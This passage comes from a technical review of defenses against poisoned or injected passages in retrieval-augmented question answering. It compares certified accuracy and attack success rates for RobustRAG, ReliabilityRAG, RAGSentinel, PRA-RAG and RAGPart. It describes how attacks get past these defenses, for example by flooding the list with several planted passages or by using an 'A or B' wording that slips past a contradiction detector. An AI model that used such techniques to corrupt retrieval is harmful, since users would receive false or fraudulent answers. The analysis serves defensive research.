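A defense's measured ASR can rise sharply after a small change to the test. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) surveyed 21 published evaluations of defenses and found that at least 8 used planted texts with the same recognizable feature. When they removed that feature, the share of planted texts that one filter failed to screen out rose from 19.1% to 76.3%, and the retriever still returned 93% of the altered texts. The filter had apparently learned to rely on how the test texts were made, which a real attacker could easily change.

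The number of planted passages can matter just as much. Dahal and Xiong tested two detectors that make the system refuse to answer when the retrieval scores show an unusual pattern. On HotpotQA, with one planted passage per question, each detector stopped 59 of the 60 responses that contained the attacker's answer. With five, neither stopped any of the 96 such responses, because the planted passages filled most of the list and no longer stood out.

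Attacks designed for a specific defense are a harder test. In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025) built a filter that removes passages that receive unusually high attention from the model. They also designed attacks to get past this filter, which succeeded up to 35% of the time, more often than existing attacks. Reporting the higher figure makes their evaluation more credible, though a stronger attack may still exist. When Nasr and colleagues adapted attacks to other defenses, success rates often rose by much more.

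A new attack inside the threat ball can't lower a valid certified accuracy figure. However, a certificate that covers only one malicious passage would give no guarantee against the five-passage attack that defeated the detectors.

### What each measure is good for

An ordinary pipeline that nobody knows how to certify has a certified accuracy of 0% whether it uses Llama-2 or GPT-5.5, so an operator choosing between two such systems has to rely on attack tests. These tests also show what attackers can do with public methods, which the operator is most likely to face first.

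Targeted ASR also distinguishes between harms that certified accuracy counts equally. If a customer asks for a bank's telephone number, "I don't know" is an inconvenience, but a fraudster's number could cost the customer a lot of money. An operator who cares mainly about fraud may reasonably prefer a system that often refuses to answer under attack, even if its certified accuracy is low.

Certified accuracy and ASR can favor different defenses. With GPT-5.2, Zhurekbay and colleagues found ASRs of 8% to 37% for RobustRAG, but only 4% to 12% for AstuteRAG, which has the model check the passages against what it learned in training. AstuteRAG has no certificate, and in the same tests with Mistral-7B its ASR reached 86%. Its low ASRs with GPT-5.2 may depend on how much that model learned in training about these questions, which all come from older public datasets. They could be a poor guide to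 how well AstuteRAG would work on questions about this morning's news, where the model would have little to check the passages against.

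## How results are reported and how to read them

The main published certified accuracies for retrieval-augmented question answering come from Xiang and colleagues' tests of RobustRAG. They randomly drew 100 questions from RealtimeQA, a collection of questions about the news, and 100 from Natural Questions. They ran the news questions twice, once with four answer options and once without, and also had the system write biographies of 50 people.

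The experiments used Google Search to find passages for every question. In the question-answering tests, each passage was a web page's title plus the short snippet Google shows under it. For the biographies, GPT-3.5 condensed the full pages. The system received ten passages (k = 10), and the attacker could inject one (k' = 1).

The table compares clean accuracy with certified accuracy. For Llama-2 on short answers, it shows the results for whichever of the two free-text rules had the higher certified accuracy.

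| Questions | Model and combining rule | Clean, no defense | Clean, RobustRAG | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | Mistral-7B, voting | 80% | 81% | 71% |
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | Llama-2-7B, voting | 82% | 78% | 69% |
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | GPT-3.5, voting | 80.4% | 76.4% | 69.6% |
| RealtimeQA, short answer | Mistral-7B, keywords | 69% | 71% | 38% |
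| RealtimeQA, short answer | Mistral-7B, next-word probabilities | 69% | 62% | 37% |
| RealtimeQA, short answer | Llama-2-7B, better rule | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| RealtimeQA, short answer | GPT-3.5, keywords | 65.4% | 56.4% | 37.8% |
| Natural Questions | Mistral-7B, keywords | 61% | 61% | 26% |
| Natural Questions | GPT-3.5, keywords | 58.8% | 54.2% | 37.0% |

Across both free-text rules, the two open models had certified accuracies of 31% to 38% on the short-answer news questions and 26% to 36% on Natural Questions. The defense lowered clean accuracy by at most 9 points in these results. The gap between correct answers and provably safe ones was much larger. On Natural Questions, Mistral with keywords gave 61 correct answers, and only 26 of them had a certificate.

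These figures come from the later version of the paper. Between the earlier version and this one, certified accuracy for Mistral with keywords fell from 45% to 38% on the short news questions and from 47% to 26% on Natural Questions. Clean accuracy rose from 59% to 71% and from 54% to 61%, respectively. Changes in prompts or settings probably explain the differences, but a result quoted for "RobustRAG with keywords" is ambiguous without the version.

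The GPT-3.5 figures are the same in both versions, so they probably come from the older set-up and can't safely be compared with the newer Mistral figures. They are also averages over five runs, because OpenAI's model sometimes gave different responses to the same prompt, whereas RobustRAG's proof assumes that the response is always the same. The 37.8% is therefore an estimate of how often the certification procedure succeeds, and it doesn't guarantee any particular answer.

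### Why multiple choice scores higher

One of the news questions asks which species' females fake their own deaths to avoid unwanted males. The reference answer is "frogs". In a case study, Mistral read five passages separately and answered "European common frogs", "Some frogs", "Dragonflies", "Female frogs" and "Female frogs".

Suppose an attacker injects one passage, which pushes out the fifth. If the question came with answer options, the four remaining passages would presumably give three votes to frogs and one to dragonflies. That lead of 2 is larger than k' = 1, so the answer has a certificate.

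Without options, the keyword "frog" has a count of 3 and the threshold is at most 1.5, so "frog" always survives. Ten other words and phrases, including "dragonfly", "Dragonflies", "european" and "female", have a count of 1, and the attacker decides which of them also survive. That makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible final prompts. The answer has a certificate only if Mistral names frogs in response to all of them, including the one containing only "dragonfly", "Dragonflies" and "frog".

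As with Llama-2, far more of Mistral's correct answers had a certificate when the news questions were multiple choice (88%) than when the same questions required short answers (54%). The short-answer figures are the relevant ones for products that answer typed questions in free text.

### Larger attacks, longer lists and bigger groups

The earlier version of the paper reports certified accuracies for up to three injected passages among ten, again with Mistral, using stricter keyword thresholds (α = 0.5 and β = 5). At these settings, a word that appears only in three malicious responses can't pass the threshold as long as at least four genuine passages produce an answer.

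| Questions and combining rule | k' = 1 | k' = 2 | k' = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice, voting | 71% | 60% | 53% |
| RealtimeQA, keywords | 44% | 38% | 34% |
| RealtimeQA, next-word probabilities | 41% | 27% | 20% |
| Natural Questions, keywords | 46% | 40% | 27% |
| Natural Questions, next-word probabilities | 34% | 18% | 4% |

When the attacker controlled three passages instead of one, voting and keywords kept about three quarters of their certificates on news questions. The next-word rule lost half of its certificates on news and nearly all of them on Natural Questions. It requires a gap between the two leading tokens that grows with the number of passages the attacker controls (k'), and a single gap that is too narrow prevents the answer from being certified.

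Stricter keyword thresholds help against larger attacks, but they also discard correct words that only a few passages mention. As Xiang and colleagues raised the thresholds, clean accuracy (accuracy when there is no attack) on the news questions fell from 59% to as low as 52%.

Xiang and colleagues also varied the number of passages from 2 to 20. Both clean and certified accuracy rose with more passages, though only slightly beyond ten, since lower-ranked search results add little new information. The attacker controlled one passage throughout, so part of the rise in certified accuracy comes from a weaker attack, as one passage is a smaller share of twenty than of ten. But an attacker who can get one page into the top ten results may well get two into the top twenty.

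Extra passages help only if they contain the answer. Another news question was which organization had suffered a cyberattack on its unclassified websites. Only one of the five passages in the case study mentioned NATO, the correct answer. The undefended system processed all five together and answered correctly. RobustRAG processed them separately and got four different answers and one refusal. No keyword reached the threshold of 1.2, so the final prompt contained none, and Mistral answered "NASA".

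Larger groups would let the model compare passages, as the undefended system did here, but one malicious passage would spoil its whole group. Under majority voting, a certificate is possible only if fewer than half of the groups are spoiled. In the worst case, each malicious passage spoils a different group, which gives the following limits for ten passages.

| Passages per group | Number of groups | Largest k' for which a certificate is possible |
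|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 |

The system can reach these limits only if every clean group votes for the same option. An operator who pairs passages to answer harder questions halves the range of attacks that the system could withstand.

### Speed and newer models

RobustRAG runs the model at least ten times per question but took only 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as the undefended system, probably because the prompts are short and one machine can process them together. Customers of a hosted model still pay for every prompt. *PRA-RAG* criticizes RobustRAG for this overhead.

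All three models date from 2023, and nobody appears to have published certified accuracies for question answering with a model from 2025 or 2026. Papers on recent defenses with proofs report other quantities. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) proves guarantees for its method under stated assumptions and measures the method's robustness by running attacks. In *SMSR*, Sharma (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to test a defense for AI agents that store memories between sessions. His proof limits the probability of a malicious answer, so an agent that refused every question would satisfy that limit.

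A certificate obtained with Mistral-7B doesn't apply to any other model, and it is hard to guess what RobustRAG would score with a current one. A better model would probably find the right answer in more of the passages, which would raise the counts for correct keywords. But it might also write fuller responses with more stray details, giving the attacker more keywords to control.

### What 100 questions can show

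A valid certificate is a proof about one question and one list of passages. It doesn't cover other questions, or even the same question after Google's results change. When the 38% is used to predict how a system would do on new questions, it is an estimate from a sample and has sampling error.

A standard way to express that error is the Wilson interval. Write p̂ for the observed share and n for the number of questions. For 95% confidence, z is 1.96:

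$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

If 38 of 100 questions are certified, the 95% confidence interval runs from 29% to 48%. If researchers repeatedly drew 100 questions from the same source, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true share of certified questions.

The difference between 38% for keywords and 37% for next-word probabilities is therefore not evidence that either rule is better. Because both rules ran on the same questions, a direct comparison should look at the questions that only one of them certified. The keyword rule might have certified eleven questions that the next-word rule did not, and the next-word rule ten that the keyword rule did not, a split that chance easily produces. Or the keyword rule might have certified the same 37 questions plus one more, and a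 single question is not evidence either. The difference between 71% for multiple choice and 38% for short answers is evidence of a real difference, because at least 33 questions must have lost their certificate when the options were removed.

A larger test would give a narrower interval. Yang and colleagues used 700 questions in each condition of their study of faulty databases and calculated a margin of ±3.7 points at 50% accuracy. Estimating a certified accuracy near 38% to within 3 points would take about 1,000 questions.

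Xiang and colleagues used only 100 short-answer questions because certification can be expensive, but their figures suggest that they could have included more. Answering and certifying the questions for one setting took less than 30 minutes, so 1,000 questions would take about five hours at that rate. Searches cost $70 for 2,500. Certifying the biographies was slower, taking up to 24 hours for all 50.

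Sharma's tests show how misleading a very small sample can be. He wrote 15 scenarios in which an attacker plants a false company policy, such as a wrong spending limit, in an agent's memory. In one run through the 15, the attack succeeded twice against his defense, a rate of 13.3%. Over 30 runs of each scenario, the rate was 37.8%. The Wilson interval for 2 successes out of 15 is 4% to 38%, so the single run did not rule out a rate of 37.8%.

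Repeated trials of the same scenarios also can't replace new scenarios. Sharma gives an interval of 33.4% to 42.3% for his 450 trials, but success rates for individual scenarios ranged from 6.7% to 56.7%, so another set of 15 could have produced a quite different average. The narrow interval describes how the defense performs on these 15 scenarios and is much weaker evidence about company policies in general.

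How researchers select their questions can matter as much as how many they use. Xiang and colleagues kept only questions for which Google returned at least 20 valid passages. This excludes many questions with little web coverage, which are the easiest to attack. Their certified accuracies are therefore estimates for questions that the web covers fairly well, and would probably be lower for other questions.

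### What the scorer accepts

The certificates for short answers guarantee that every reachable response contains an accepted answer, but not that the rest of the response is true. If the accepted answer is "frogs", the reply "Dragonflies, although some frogs do it too" scores 1, so a question could count as certified even if an attacker can make the system give this reply. Short reference answers are especially prone to false matches. If the correct number is 5, a scorer that looks only for that character also accepts 15.

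The tests limited the opportunity for this kind of error, partly because Mistral and Llama could write no more than 20 tokens per answer. With a high enough threshold, the keyword rule also keeps the attacker's words out of the final prompt, so a false name has to come from a genuine passage or from the model itself. The error can still occur, as with "Dragonflies", which came from a genuine passage.

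A scorer can also reject good answers. The passage about dragonflies describes females that drop from the sky and play dead when a male pursues them, so "dragonflies" is a defensible answer, but it scores 0. If the only accepted answer is "frogs", even "female frog" scores 0. To reduce such errors, Xiang and colleagues had GPT-4 write alternative answers for each question. They asked for as many as possible, which helps the scorer accept plurals and alternative names but may also make it accept answers that are too loose, such as "amphibians".

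The two kinds of error affect certified accuracy differently. A question loses its certificate if the scorer wrongly rejects even one reachable response. Suppose a scorer rejects 2% of correct responses at random, and a question has 16 different reachable responses, all correct. The chance that the scorer rejects at least one is

$$1 - 0.98^{16} \approx 28\%$$

A scorer that is 98% reliable on single responses could therefore remove more than a quarter of the certificates on questions like this. Wrongly accepted responses inflate the figure only if the scorer accepts every wrong response that the attacker can cause, which is most likely when there are only one or two.

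Reading the responses would settle much of this. At the setting used for short answers, the next-word rule certifies a question only if exactly one response is reachable, so someone could read the 37 certified responses on the news questions in a few minutes and count any that also state a falsehood. The keyword rule can have hundreds of reachable responses per question, but certification already generates them all, so the researchers could publish them or check a sample.

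### Biographies, judges and sampled minimums

Xiang and colleagues used language models to evaluate biographies because searching for a piece of text can't establish whether a biography is accurate. GPT-4 wrote a reference text from each person's Wikipedia article, and GPT-3.5 rated the factual accuracy of each biography from 1 to 10. The researchers then multiplied the ratings by ten. They chose GPT-3.5 over GPT-4 for the scoring because it cost less.

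A certificate for a biography guarantees a minimum rating from this judge. If the judge overlooks an invented award and gives the biography 80, the certificate guarantees the 80. Random variation in the judge's ratings causes a different error. Suppose the judge gives most biographies of a certain quality a 70 but occasionally gives one a 50. The lowest rating among 100 equally good biographies will probably be 50, so the certified score would understate their quality.

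Researchers who use a model as a judge should report how they checked it. Sharma used Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge the responses in his tests. To check it, he had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejudge 84 of the responses, and the two models agreed on 97.6%. He concluded that the judge hadn't distorted his results, but he collected no human judgments. Two models from the same company may make the same mistakes, so their agreement shows that the judgments are consistent but not that they are right.

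Some of the biography scores have a more basic problem. When the next-word rule left too many possible biographies to rate, sometimes more than 1,000, Xiang and colleagues rated a random sample of 100 and recorded the lowest rating. If 𝒮 is the sample and ℛ is the full set of possible responses, then

$$\min_{r \in \mathcal{S}} M(r, a) \;\ge\; \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} M(r, a)$$

because the sample can miss the worst response but can't contain a worse one. A valid certificate must never overstate the minimum, and this method can err only by overstating it.

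A random sample is likely to miss the worst responses. If one of 1,024 possible biographies is much worse than the rest, a random sample of 100 will miss it 90% of the time. If five are, the sample will miss all of them about 60% of the time. Even a rare bad response matters because the attacker tries to cause the worst one, though it would matter little if responses occurred at random.

| Model | Setting η | Rating without an attack | Lowest rating under attack | Responses rated |
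|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 71.2 | 45.6 | Sample for some biographies |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | 63.4 | 51.2 | All |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 70.6 | 38.8 | Sample for some biographies |
| Llama-2-7B | 4 | 62.4 | 41.6 | All |

Xiang and colleagues mark the sampled scores as approximations, but people can easily omit the mark when they copy a number into another table. The 45.6 and 38.8 are estimates, and the guaranteed values could be much lower. The comparison between settings is more reliable. For both models, η = 4 has the higher minimum even though the sampled score for η = 1 may be too high. If it is, rating every response would widen the lead of η = 4.

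### What a report should state

A complete statement of one RobustRAG result might read as follows:

With Mistral-7B-Instruct and ten passages from Google Search, the keyword rule answered 71 of 100 RealtimeQA questions correctly. For 38 of those 71, or 38% of all questions (95% interval 29% to 48%), a deterministic proof shows that no single injected passage can make the answer wrong. An answer counts as correct if it contains an accepted answer. Questions with more than 15 disputed keywords count as failures.

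Most published figures come with much less detail than this, particularly in abstracts and in other researchers' tables. The next table shows how readers can misinterpret a figure when a detail is missing.

| Missing detail | How the figure can mislead |
|---|---|
| Passages retrieved (k) | "Withstands one malicious passage" could mean one in five or one in twenty. |
| Passages the attacker controls (k') | The same voting system scores 71% against one malicious passage and 53% against three. |
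| Clean accuracy | Mistral and GPT-3.5 both have about 38% on short news answers, but without an attack they answer 71% and 56.4% correctly. |
| Model | A reader may assume that a result for a small model from 2023 applies to the model in a current product. |
| Scorer | A guaranteed rating from GPT-3.5 can pass for a guarantee of accuracy. |
| Sample size | A lead of one question in 100 looks like a ranking. |

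The type of attack matters as well as the number of corrupted passages. RobustRAG's keyword rule, for example, scored ten points lower on the news questions when the attacker could replace a passage instead of adding one. For attack tests, *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) recorded the edits that three corruption methods made to passages and found that the same nominal level of corruption produced very different amounts of change. A paper that reports only "30% of passages corrupted" could therefore be describing a severe attack or one that barely altered the text.

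Researchers should also say how they scored questions they couldn't certify. Xiang and colleagues score a question 0 if it has too many keyword combinations to check, so their result remains a valid lower bound. If 20 of the 100 news questions had exceeded the limit and another team had left them out, the same 38 certificates would give a certified accuracy of 47.5% (38 of 80) instead of 38%, with no improvement in the system. A separate count of the unchecked questions would also show how much certified accuracy might rise with more computing time.

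Finally, a report should state whether each proof is exact or has a chance of being wrong. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025), which defends language models against hidden triggers planted during training, gives guarantees with confidence 1 − α, where α is the permitted chance of error. If a method allowed a 5% chance of error per question, a test of 100 questions could average up to five false certificates, even if an attacker could break every answer. At the 0.1% that Cohen and colleagues allow, the effect is negligible.

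## Guarantees that do not yield certified accuracy

Several recent papers call their defenses against retrieval corruption provable or certifiable, but they don't prove that answers stay correct. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) limits the chance that a malicious passage gets through a filter. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves that its filter removes every malicious passage if certain conditions hold. *PRA-RAG* (2026) limits how far an attack can move a vector, and *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) tries to stop the system from retrieving malicious passages. All four papers test their defenses by running attacks. None reports certified accuracy, which Xiang and colleagues do report for RobustRAG.

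### Why a clean context is not enough

Suppose an attacker plants a passage naming Mount Fuji as the highest mountain, and a filter removes it. The model then reads five genuine passages, three about climbers on K2 and two advertising boots, and answers "K2". The filter's guarantee holds, but the answer is wrong, so τ is 0.

Write C for a context, meaning the passages that the filter lets through. For the question to count towards certified accuracy, the researchers would also have to show that

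$$M\big(\mathrm{LLM}(i \oplus q \oplus C),\, a\big) = 1 \quad \text{for every context } C \text{ that an attack could leave}$$

A context free of poison does not guarantee a correct answer. With no attack, Quan and colleagues' system answered only 61% to 82% of questions correctly, depending on the model and dataset.

A small shift in a vector doesn't guarantee a correct answer either, because the model may answer wrongly even with no shift. If the vector does shift, researchers also need to know how large a shift the model can tolerate before its answer becomes wrong, and nobody has a practical way to calculate that for a large language model.

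### Choosing passages that agree

Like RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG has the model answer from each passage separately and drops the passages that lead to refusals. A smaller model, trained to detect contradictions, then compares every pair of answers. The system looks for the largest group of passages whose answers don't contradict each other and settles ties in favor of higher-ranked passages. Finally, it puts the whole group into one ordinary prompt, so the model can combine facts from several passages.

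The main theorem assumes that the attacker controls at most one fifth of the passages. Write m for the number of genuine passages, ε₁ for the chance that the detector reports a contradiction between two genuine answers, and ε₂ for the chance that it misses one between a genuine answer and a malicious one. The theorem requires

$$\varepsilon_1 < \frac{s}{m}, \qquad \varepsilon_2 < \frac{(1-s)\,m - 1}{(1+d)\,e\,m}$$

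where s is a constant between 0 and ½, d is a constant between 0 and 1, and e is about 2.718. If both limits hold and the list is long enough, the chance of selecting a malicious passage falls exponentially as the list grows.

With ten passages, two of them malicious, and s = ¼, ε₁ must be below about 3% and ε₂ below about 23%. The limit on ε₁ falls as the list grows, reaching 0.6% with 40 genuine passages. On standard tests, the detector labels about 91% of ordinary sentence pairs correctly, and 70% of pairs written to be difficult. The tests use three labels and different kinds of text, so these scores don't measure ε₁ or ε₂ directly, but they give no indication that the limits are easy to meet.

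The proof also guarantees very little for lists of practical length. One term in its failure probability is

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{s\,(m-1)}{6}\right)$$

With s = ¼, an example value from the paper, this term is 54% for twenty passages, four of them malicious. The proof can then guarantee at most a 46% probability of a clean selection. The term falls to 5% only at about 90 passages, but the exact search for the largest group is practical only up to about 20.

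The true probability is likely much better than this. *ReliabilityRAG* reports 5,000 simulated cases for each of several settings, with a 5% chance of false contradictions and a 20% or 40% chance of missed ones. Malicious passages almost never got into the largest group until about three of ten passages, or seven of twenty, were malicious.

Both the proof and the simulations assume that the detector's errors are independent, which is hard to justify. Suppose the detector misses 20% of contradictions, and nine genuine passages all lead to the answer "Everest". If its errors were independent, the chance of missing the contradiction with "Fuji" all nine times would be 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. But the detector compares the same two answers each time, so it will give the same result all nine times, and the chance of missing all nine is 20%. An attacker can also look for a wording that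 the detector gets wrong.

ReliabilityRAG tests such an attack. Its detector rarely finds a contradiction between "A" and "A or B", so the attack plants an instruction to answer "A or B", where B is false. In a version of ReliabilityRAG that handles 50 passages, the malicious passage was selected for 72% of questions, up from 61%, when this attack was placed in the top-ranked passage. Accuracy did not fall, because the model often chose the correct half of "A or B". A more dangerous passage might give the right answer when the model reads it alone but include an instruction that takes effect only alongside other passages. The detector would find no contradiction, and the passage would then share a prompt with all the others.

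The malicious passage was selected for 61% of questions in this test, even without an adapted attack, although the paper gives a failure probability of about 2% in an example with the same settings. This version repeatedly samples two passages, favoring high-ranked ones, and compares the answers from 20 samples. The top passage starts with about 10% of the total weight, so a sample avoids it 81% of the time. The theorem for this version requires that probability to be above 50%, and the 2% also assumes that the selection step never fails when most samples are clean.

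However, the system drops irrelevant passages, which increases the weight of the rest. If only a quarter of the other passages' weight were left, the top passage would have about 31%, and a sample would avoid it only 48% of the time, so the theorem would guarantee nothing. The main theorem has a similar problem, because its limit of one fifth also applies only to relevant passages. On average, 26% of the passages for the news questions contained the correct answer word for word. If only those passages lead to an answer, ten genuine passages include fewer than three relevant ones, and a single malicious passage makes up more than a quarter of the relevant list.

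The paper defends its assumption about contradictions by pointing to the attacker's goal. Someone who wants an AI search product to recommend their own car must get it to make a claim that isn't in the genuine pages, and the detector looks for this difference. The paper also argues that a defense should use the search ranking, because search companies have more than twenty years of experience keeping manipulated pages out of the top results. Both arguments are reasonable for targeted attacks on web search, but they apply less well to a company database whose ranking measures only similarity to the question.

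Some of the system's practical robustness doesn't depend on the theorem. One test with ten passages replaced the detector's verdicts with effectively random ones, and accuracy under an injected instruction was 51% to 55%. An undefended system's accuracy was 49% when the instruction was in the top passage and 12% when it was in the bottom one.

Here, an injection attack that fails to get its passage selected has no influence over which of the surviving genuine passages the system chooses. Running the model once per question would therefore be enough to check whether a clean context leads to a correct answer. The resulting certified accuracy would depend on the selection step working, so it would be weaker than RobustRAG's, but it would be much more informative than a statement about passages alone.

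### Looking for outliers

RAGSentinel scores individual passages with a separate encoder, which turns text into vectors, instead of asking the language model to judge them. The encoder processes the question alone and then with each passage. The difference between the two vectors shows how the passage changes the encoder's internal state. The system subtracts the average difference, which mostly reflects the shared topic, and scores each passage by how far its remaining vector points away from the majority and from its nearest neighbors. The language model then receives at most half of the passages, those closest to the consensus.

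The theorem requires that malicious passages are a minority, that the vectors for genuine passages lie close together, and that every malicious vector lies far enough from every genuine one. Under these conditions, the language model reads exactly half of the passages (rounded up), all of them genuine. Unlike the theorem for ReliabilityRAG, this one involves no probability.

These conditions are more demanding than they sound. Because the system subtracts the average, the vectors for all the passages add up to zero. With nine genuine passages and one malicious one, the malicious vector z must be nine times as long as the average genuine vector μ, and point the opposite way. The theorem also requires μ to be longer than 1.25 times Δ, the largest distance between any two genuine vectors. It follows that

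$$\lVert z \rVert = 9\,\lVert \mu \rVert > 9 \times 1.25\,\Delta = 11.25\,\Delta$$

The malicious vector must therefore be more than eleven times as long as the largest distance between any two genuine ones. Search results that include advertisements, fragments and pages on related topics are unlikely to be this uniform.

The theorem's conditions fail in one of the paper's case studies. The question was at what age people can withdraw money from a retirement account, and two planted passages said 45. One of them scored 1.84, which put it closer to the consensus than two genuine passages that scored 1.92 and 1.95. The conditions imply that every malicious passage is farther from the consensus than every genuine one, so at least one condition did not hold. The filter still removed both planted passages, and the system answered correctly. The scores should be treated with some caution, because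 the paper's formula can't give a value above 2, but the case studies list scores as high as 3.96.

Quan and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder's vectors don't always distinguish false passages from the rest, and say that filtering should succeed when their condition holds. In tests with Mistral-7B, the filter missed 5% to 10% of poisoned passages, and at least one condition must have failed for each one it missed.

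An attacker can try to violate the separation condition by writing a false passage that affects the encoder in the same way as a genuine one. Quan and colleagues assume that the attacker has no access to the encoder, but they also tested three adapted attacks that used the same encoder as the default version of the defense. These attacks generated 50 false passages per question and chose the one most likely to get past a particular part of the filter. They succeeded 3% to 11% of the time, compared with 4% to 9% for the ordinary attack. This is encouraging, but choosing among 50 ready-made passages is a fairly weak form of adaptation, and an attacker could instead keep rewriting a passage until it passes.

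Even when the theorem holds, the attacker can influence which genuine passages the model reads, because the malicious passage affects the average and therefore every score. For a question about which television network broadcast an episode, the passage closest to the consensus described an educational video about teenage love. The system answered correctly because other passages in the context named NBC. An attacker who could steer the filter towards irrelevant passages could prevent a correct answer without getting a false passage through.

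Researchers could account for this by testing every possible context. After one injection into a list of ten, nine genuine passages remain, and they form 126 groups of five. Their order also depends on their scores, so each group has 120 possible orders, which makes 15,120 prompts. This is fewer than the 32,768 that Xiang and colleagues allow for one question. If every response were correct, the answer would have a certificate that depends on the separation condition.

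### A limit on an angle

PRA-RAG (ACL, July 2026) represents groups of passages as vectors. In its main tests, it retrieves eight passages, forms all 56 groups of three, and joins each group's three vectors into one. It then looks for a group at the center of the smallest ball that contains more than half of the 56. The language model receives a weighted average of that group's three vectors instead of the original text.

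One malicious passage can appear in only 21 of the 56 groups, so the other 35 are still a majority. This limits how far an attack can move the center. *PRA-RAG* proves an upper limit on the angle between the centers with and without an attack, and averages this limit over the test questions.

Averages under attack ranged from 0.84 to 2.34 radians, or from 48 to 134 degrees. For comparison, vectors for completely unrelated texts would be at about 90 degrees. Even 48 degrees allows a lot of damage. If the three passages in the chosen group have vectors of equal length, and one is replaced by an unrelated passage at 90 degrees, the joined vector turns by

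$$\arccos\!\left(\frac{1 + 1 + 0}{3}\right) \approx 48^\circ$$

A malicious passage about the same topic as the question would usually cause a smaller change. The lowest average in the paper's main results is therefore consistent with a third of the chosen group being malicious, and an average above 90 degrees is consistent with the whole group being malicious. In addition, the theorem applies to the joined vector, but the language model receives the average of the three, which can turn by a different angle.

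According to the paper's main text, the method doesn't need clean and poisoned passages to be strictly separated, but according to the appendix, separation is necessary. These statements are probably about different claims. The limit on the angle follows from the majority of clean groups alone, but a guarantee that the chosen group is clean also requires clean and poisoned groups to be distinguishable.

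Some of the published limits don't meet even the majority condition. One experiment uses twenty passages, of which 20%, or four, are poisoned.

| Passages per group | All groups | Groups without a poisoned passage | Clean share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,140 | 560 | 49% |
| 4 | 4,845 | 1,820 | 38% |
| 5 | 15,504 | 4,368 | 28% |

Clean groups are a minority in every row, so the proof doesn't apply. The reported angle still shrinks as the groups grow, from about 1.21 to 0.95 radians on one dataset, and the paper interprets this as greater robustness. Those figures measure distances between vectors but aren't certified limits on an attack.

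PRA-RAG has an advantage over RobustRAG's certificates in that an operator could calculate its limit from the list the system has just retrieved, without knowing the clean passages or the right answer. This is possible because a clean list and an attacked list differ by the same number of passages whichever one you start from. An unusually large angle might be a useful warning, although it wouldn't show whether the answer was wrong.

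### Defending the retriever

RAGPart splits each document into fragments and converts each fragment into a vector. It averages the vectors for different combinations of fragments, searches once with each combination, and returns the documents that appear most often across the results. If an attacker has added a few words to make a document match a question, those words should have less effect on most combinations. RAGMask hides short stretches of text one at a time and removes a stretch if hiding it sharply lowers the document's similarity to the question.

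Majority voting over fragments can give a guarantee when the system returns only one document. Pathmanathan and colleagues explain that the guarantee no longer holds when the system returns several, as question answering usually requires. Suppose five searches each return two documents. A genuine document A comes first in four of them, and a malicious document M comes first in the fifth, which the attacker has corrupted. M might also come second in two other searches, because its remaining text is on the right topic. A then has five mentions, M has three, and two other documents have one each. A system that returns the two most frequent documents would therefore return M along with A.

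RAGPart also comes with a theoretical argument that it works better than joining the fragments before converting them into vectors. That argument gives no upper limit on how often either method retrieves a malicious document. An attacker who writes the whole document can also easily break the assumption that only a few fragments are poisoned, by repeating the question in every fragment.

Pathmanathan and colleagues report attack success rates, but they count an attack as successful when the system retrieves at least one malicious document. A model might ignore that document, or answer wrongly when every document is genuine, so these rates aren't comparable with the attack success rates in the other papers. Their defenses consistently lowered the rate in tests on two datasets, four retrievers and four kinds of attack. They worked on retrieval because RobustRAG needs several documents that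 each contain the full answer, and a separate run of the language model for each one. Their defenses need neither, and an operator could combine them with RobustRAG to reduce the number of malicious passages it has to withstand.

### What these defenses offer instead

Three of the papers compare their own method with the keyword version of RobustRAG on Natural Questions, using Mistral-7B and one malicious passage.

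| Tests in | RobustRAG, clean accuracy | RobustRAG, accuracy under attack | RobustRAG, ASR | New defense, clean accuracy | New defense, accuracy under attack | New defense, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ReliabilityRAG* | 46.4% | 44.0% | Not given | 60.0% | 58.0% | Not given |
| Quan and colleagues | 64% | 69% | 11% | 69% | 63% | 4% |
| *PRA-RAG* | 67% | 66% | 9% | 60% | 62% | 1% |

The top row is for an instruction injected into the last of ten passages. The other two rows are for PoisonedRAG, with ten and eight passages. RobustRAG's clean accuracy varies from 46% to 67% across the three papers, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

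ReliabilityRAG was clearly more accurate than RobustRAG in ReliabilityRAG's own tests. RAGSentinel and PRA-RAG had lower attack success rates (ASR) than RobustRAG, but RobustRAG gave more correct answers under attack. However, RAGSentinel did better on both measures on HotpotQA, which has multi-passage questions, answering 63% correctly with an ASR of 9%, compared with 57% and 30% for RobustRAG. In its own tests on the same dataset, PRA-RAG had an ASR of only 3% but answered only 37% correctly, so about 60% of its responses were neither correct nor the attacker's target answer.

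The best argument for ReliabilityRAG is its performance on longer texts, where reducing passages to keywords loses much detail. When Mistral-7B wrote biographies, GPT-4o gave them an average score of 73.5 out of 100 with ReliabilityRAG and 58.6 with RobustRAG. With one injected instruction, the scores fell to about 70 to 72 for ReliabilityRAG and about 57 for RobustRAG. For an operator whose product writes summaries, that difference may matter more than a certificate that covers only short answers.

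ReliabilityRAG relies on passage ranking, which makes it more vulnerable when the malicious passage comes first. In its version for 50 passages, the ASR on news questions with Mistral-7B was about 22% when the attack was in the top passage and 1% when it was in the last. RobustRAG's ASR was about the same in every position, and lower than ReliabilityRAG's in the top one. The 22% figure is more relevant to an operator who expects attackers to edit pages that already rank well.

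### Limits on the average error

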